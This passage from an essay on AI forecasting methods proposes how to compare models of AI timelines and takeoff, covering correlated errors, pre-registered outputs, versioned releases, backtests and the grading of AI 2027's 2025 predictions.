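With K at 18 and a six-week pause at the start, T is 18.5 months, so TED-AI arrives about 15 days late. The delay is shorter than the pause because chips accumulate during the pause and make later research faster. If the pause comes in month 15, the delay is about five weeks, because the lab has less time left to benefit from the extra chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simpler model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. If compute stopped growing for six weeks and then resumed its old rate, time horizons in a model of this kind would eventually be about six weeks behind their previous path. The model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute. This assumption is contestable, and it rules out a software intelligence explosion.

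These delays of two days, two weeks and six weeks are for three different policies. Lifland delays one training run, Gan's lab stops all capability research, and the last calculation freezes the growth of compute. A model run that tests such a policy has to specify which activity stops, how the idle chips are used, when the delay starts, and whether it covers one company or all of them. Some models can't represent a delayed training run. In the Full Takeoff Model, for example, better algorithms improve AI immediately, without a new training run.

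#### Is a result of two days too precise?

The difference between two simulations can be much more precise than the date either one gives. If both use the same random draw and differ only in the delay, most of the uncertainty about the date affects both equally and cancels in the subtraction. A model can therefore estimate an effect of two or three days even though its 90th percentile for AC was once 2062.

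Errors in the equations may not cancel. If the model misjudges how well a company can keep improving algorithms while it waits, the delay will be wrong in the same direction in every draw, and the narrow range will not show the error. The organisers should therefore publish the range across models next to each model's own range. They should also round the results, because "days rather than months" is about as precise as the six-week run allows.

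The critic titotal objected more broadly to precise AI forecasts and advised readers to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replied that it had never asked anyone to trust its model completely, and that the alternative to modeling is intuition alone. That is a good defence of building models, but it doesn't justify acting on small differences between their results. Sarma and colleagues take a position close to titotal's and recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than planning around a single estimate.

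### Rules for the teams and the organisers

Before the round begins, each team should publish its code and deposit a numbered version of it with the input file. The organisers register in advance which outputs will be compared, including their definitions, units, years and percentiles, so that nobody can choose the most flattering measure after seeing the results. They then rerun every model themselves.

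Registration also makes it harder for teams to tune their models towards one another. If everyone submits sealed results on the same day, no team can see the others' forecasts first and adjust its inputs to match. Teams can still do this before the next round. Something like this probably happened in climate economics, where models had similar baselines after years of comparison. Teams should therefore log a reason for every change they make between rounds. If a forecast moves towards the average and the team has logged no new data or corrected error, readers can discount the agreement.

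The organiser should not have a model in the comparison or depend on funding from a company whose progress the models predict. This excludes the AI Futures Project, METR and Epoch AI, which all have their own models, although their data would be essential. Sarma and colleagues illustrate the danger of such funding with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day the company announced a new model's score. Their review recommends spreading this kind of testing across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, so that it doesn't depend on one institution.

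#### Choices that tilt the result

A neutral organiser can still bias a comparison through the choice of experiments. Sognnæs (2019), in *Using Integrated Assessment Models to Achieve the Paris Climate Target*, argues that this happened with estimates of the cost of cutting emissions. All the estimates in the fifth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change were positive, but the wider literature includes cases in which cutting emissions saves money overall. Sognnæs found that the comparison studies behind most of the estimates had examined only factors that raise the cost. Few of the models included mechanisms that could make the cost negative, although modellers can add them.

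The same thing could happen with AI in either direction. Limited experiment compute, long training times and limits on parallel research tend to slow takeoff, so a series of rounds that tested only these would make slow takeoff look increasingly likely. Feedback from chip production and improvements in research taste tend to speed it up. The organisers could take nominations for mechanisms from people who expect a fast takeoff in one round and from people who expect a slow one in the next, and could publish the nominations they reject.

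### When related models agree

Sognnæs also used documentation to trace the ancestry of the climate-economy models in the IPCC report. The 14 most influential models formed three branches, and the largest branch produced about half of the scenarios. A result that appears in half of the scenarios may therefore reflect a choice that the builders of one ancestral model made decades ago.

The AI models also derive from common earlier models, as the history of those that forecast from computing power shows, and they use each other's results. Gan took three numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: an 18-month takeoff, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and a six-month lag between the leader and a follower. Gan acknowledges this and calls the numbers illustrative. Listing Gan's 18 months as a second estimate of takeoff speed would therefore count the AI Futures Project's judgment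 twice.

Averaging does little to correct shared errors. Guan and colleagues divide the error of an average into a bias common to the whole group, errors that are correlated between models, and errors specific to each model. Only the last kind shrinks as the number of models grows. If M models have the same error variance v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

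v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M].

If ρ is 0.8, adding more models can't reduce the typical error below 89 percent of a single model's. Adding models also doesn't reduce a bias that they all share.

Shared inputs make this worse, because if the organisers give every team a compute series that grows too fast, every model gives a date that is too early, and the dates may agree closely. The organisers should therefore use harmonised runs to find structural differences between models, and base any combined forecast on the own-inputs run, with equal weight for each branch of related models instead of each model. If four of five models belong to one branch, equal weights per model give that branch 80 percent of the total, while equal weights per branch give it 50 percent.

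### Separating new releases from different models

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate risk. It has released new versions roughly every year since 2020. In *How certain can we be about NGFS Climate Scenarios?*, Pui, Werner and colleagues (2026) compared 254 variables across four releases, five policy scenarios and three models to see whether results differed as much between releases as between scenarios or models.

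They separated two kinds of change. A new release may report different starting values, for instance because statisticians revised the figures for 2020. It may also project a different path from there, which Pui and colleagues call recalibration. The table gives the share of variables for which each kind of change was larger than the differences between scenarios or between models:

| Comparison | 2020–2025 | 2020–2050 |
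|---|---|---|
| Starting values changed more than scenarios differed | Nearly 80% | 23% |
| Starting values changed more than models differed | Over 40% | 13% |
| Recalibration changed more than scenarios differed | 85% | Nearly half |
| Recalibration changed more than models differed | About half | About a third |

Over five years, a bank that switched to a new release of the same model could therefore see its projections change as much as if it had switched to another model. Starting values matter less over 30 years, because differences between scenarios and models have time to build up. The study measures how much the projections changed but doesn't test whether they became more accurate.

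Models of AI timelines change even faster. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the December release put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had. Over the next three months, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder (AC) moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028. That shift is about as large as the 17-month gap between the April runs with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs. Someone who compared Kokotajlo's December forecast with another group's April forecast could mistake a change over time for a disagreement.

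The AI Futures Project's April revision contained both kinds of change. The new time-horizon measurements are like a revision of starting values, while Kokotajlo recalibrated by judgment when he shortened the horizon required for AC from three years to one. Going from a one-year horizon to a three-year horizon takes 1.6 doublings, which is a little over six months at four months per doubling, and less if the doublings speed up. His judgment therefore probably accounts for at most about a third of the shift.

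With archived versions of each model, the organisers could separate the effect of new data from the effect of changes to the model. In each round they would run the old version on the old data, the old version on the new data, and the new version on the new data. The difference between the first two runs is the effect of the new data, and the difference between the last two is the combined effect of everything the team changed. A fourth run, of the new version on the old data, would show how much the two effects interact.

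Rerunning archived code also helps answer the objection that models become outdated too quickly for a comparison to be useful. A phase of climate model comparison takes years, but most models of AI timelines, takeoff and growth are small enough for the organisers to rerun within days. Quarterly rounds are therefore realistic, and they would match the AI Futures Project's schedule. Sarma and colleagues think that even annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They concede that on the shortest timelines most of the forecasting infrastructure they propose would arrive too late to matter, but they consider the cost of building it small compared with the harm of not having it.

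### Running a model from an earlier date

Agreement between models is not accuracy, so a comparison also needs tests against events. One test is to start a model in the past. The organisers might choose April 2025, remove all later data, and check what the model predicts for today. Two versions of this test answer different questions:

- With the inputs people projected in April 2025, the test covers the whole forecast.
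- With the compute and staff that companies turned out to have, it mainly tests the equations.

If a model does badly with the projected inputs and well with the actual ones, its builders misjudged the inputs. If it does badly with both, something is probably wrong with its structure.

Hindsight weakens the test, since a team that designed its equations in 2026 has seen the data for 2025, even if it didn't feed them into the model. METR's doubt about testing on the past also applies, because AI contributed little to research before 2025. An earlier starting date therefore tests a model's growth trends but hardly tests its feedback loop. Archived versions avoid the hindsight problem, because nobody can adjust a model deposited in 2026 to fit data from 2027.

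### Scoring predictions along the way

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, so Sarma and colleagues propose regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Such scores can show how forecasters err and whether they improve. In an experiment they describe, both AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters had not.

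Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar ranking over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as the advances they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

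Forecasters can also overestimate progress on one measure and underestimate it on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents expected AI to score 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81 percent. The same respondents expected leading AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did.

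#### The pace of *AI 2027*

The best-known grading of this kind concerns *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75 percent in July. By August, the AI Futures Project's estimate was 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

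Some of the results for 2025 were:

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of the 80 percent time horizon | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

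The time horizon has two grades because the graph in the original scenario contained an error. Progress was on pace with a central run of the April 2025 model but well behind the curve on the published graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that if they had used their newer model in April 2025, the grade would have fallen between the two, which amounts to an informal backtest of that model.

The measured pace of progress depends heavily on how the graders average the results. In February, averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent of the scenario's pace, while averaging individual predictions gave 75 to 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures. In the scenario, takeoff takes up all of 2027. Counting from April 2025, takeoff would start in about April 2028 at 58 percent of that pace, and in about May 2027 at 84 percent. The rise to 70–90 percent in the August grading is partly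 due to dropping some older predictions rather than to faster progress. The dropped predictions included the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the slow ones.

The grade is useful evidence about near-term trends. *AI 2027* made specific predictions that many people considered far too aggressive, and progress over the following year was only somewhat slower than predicted. A forecaster who had expected benchmark scores, revenue and coding ability to stall did worse.

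This comparison provides much less evidence about takeoff. The scenario's most important claim is that AI research speeds up sharply once AI automates coding, and that stage has not arrived, so a model with strong feedback and one with none could both match the first 18 months. Scaling the remaining timeline by a constant pace also assumes that the scenario has the right shape and that its dates are merely too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not fully accept this. They expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, and after using the AI Futures Model to allow for that, they moved the projected takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

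The grade also does not separate errors in a model's inputs from errors in its structure. Progress at 75 percent of the expected pace could come from slower compute growth or from equations that overstate the effect of compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged compute growth to be mostly on pace in 2025, which suggests that slower compute growth was not the main cause. But they were very unsure about the largest training runs, and thought that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

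#### Measures that disagree

Naam uses other data and judges *AI 2027* much more harshly. At 80 percent reliability, the time horizons in the original scenario are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real research work and 114 times as long as Google's, a gap of almost seven doublings. Naam's comparison covers the autumn of 2026 and real work inside companies, whereas the grade of 1.04 covers 2025 and METR's test tasks. Both can be correct, but a reader who sees only one will get the wrong impression of how well the forecast is doing.

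The measure closest to takeoff has moved the other way. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI's speed-up of software research as behind pace, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this related measure five months ahead of the scenario. But as Tadepalli objected, this does not test the later step to superintelligence.

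The November figure could have been an excellent test of rival models if any other team had registered a probability for it. The most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4 percent chance to an acceleration that large. If another model had given it 20 percent, the event would favour that model by at least five to one, shifting equal weights on the two models to about 83 and 17 percent. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain, and one at the low end of METR's range would have been much less surprising.

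Registering such questions in advance would fix the first problem, and specifying the measurement would reduce the second. In the next round, each team could give the probability that METR, using the same method at the same company, will find by a stated month that AI has at least doubled the pace of progress.
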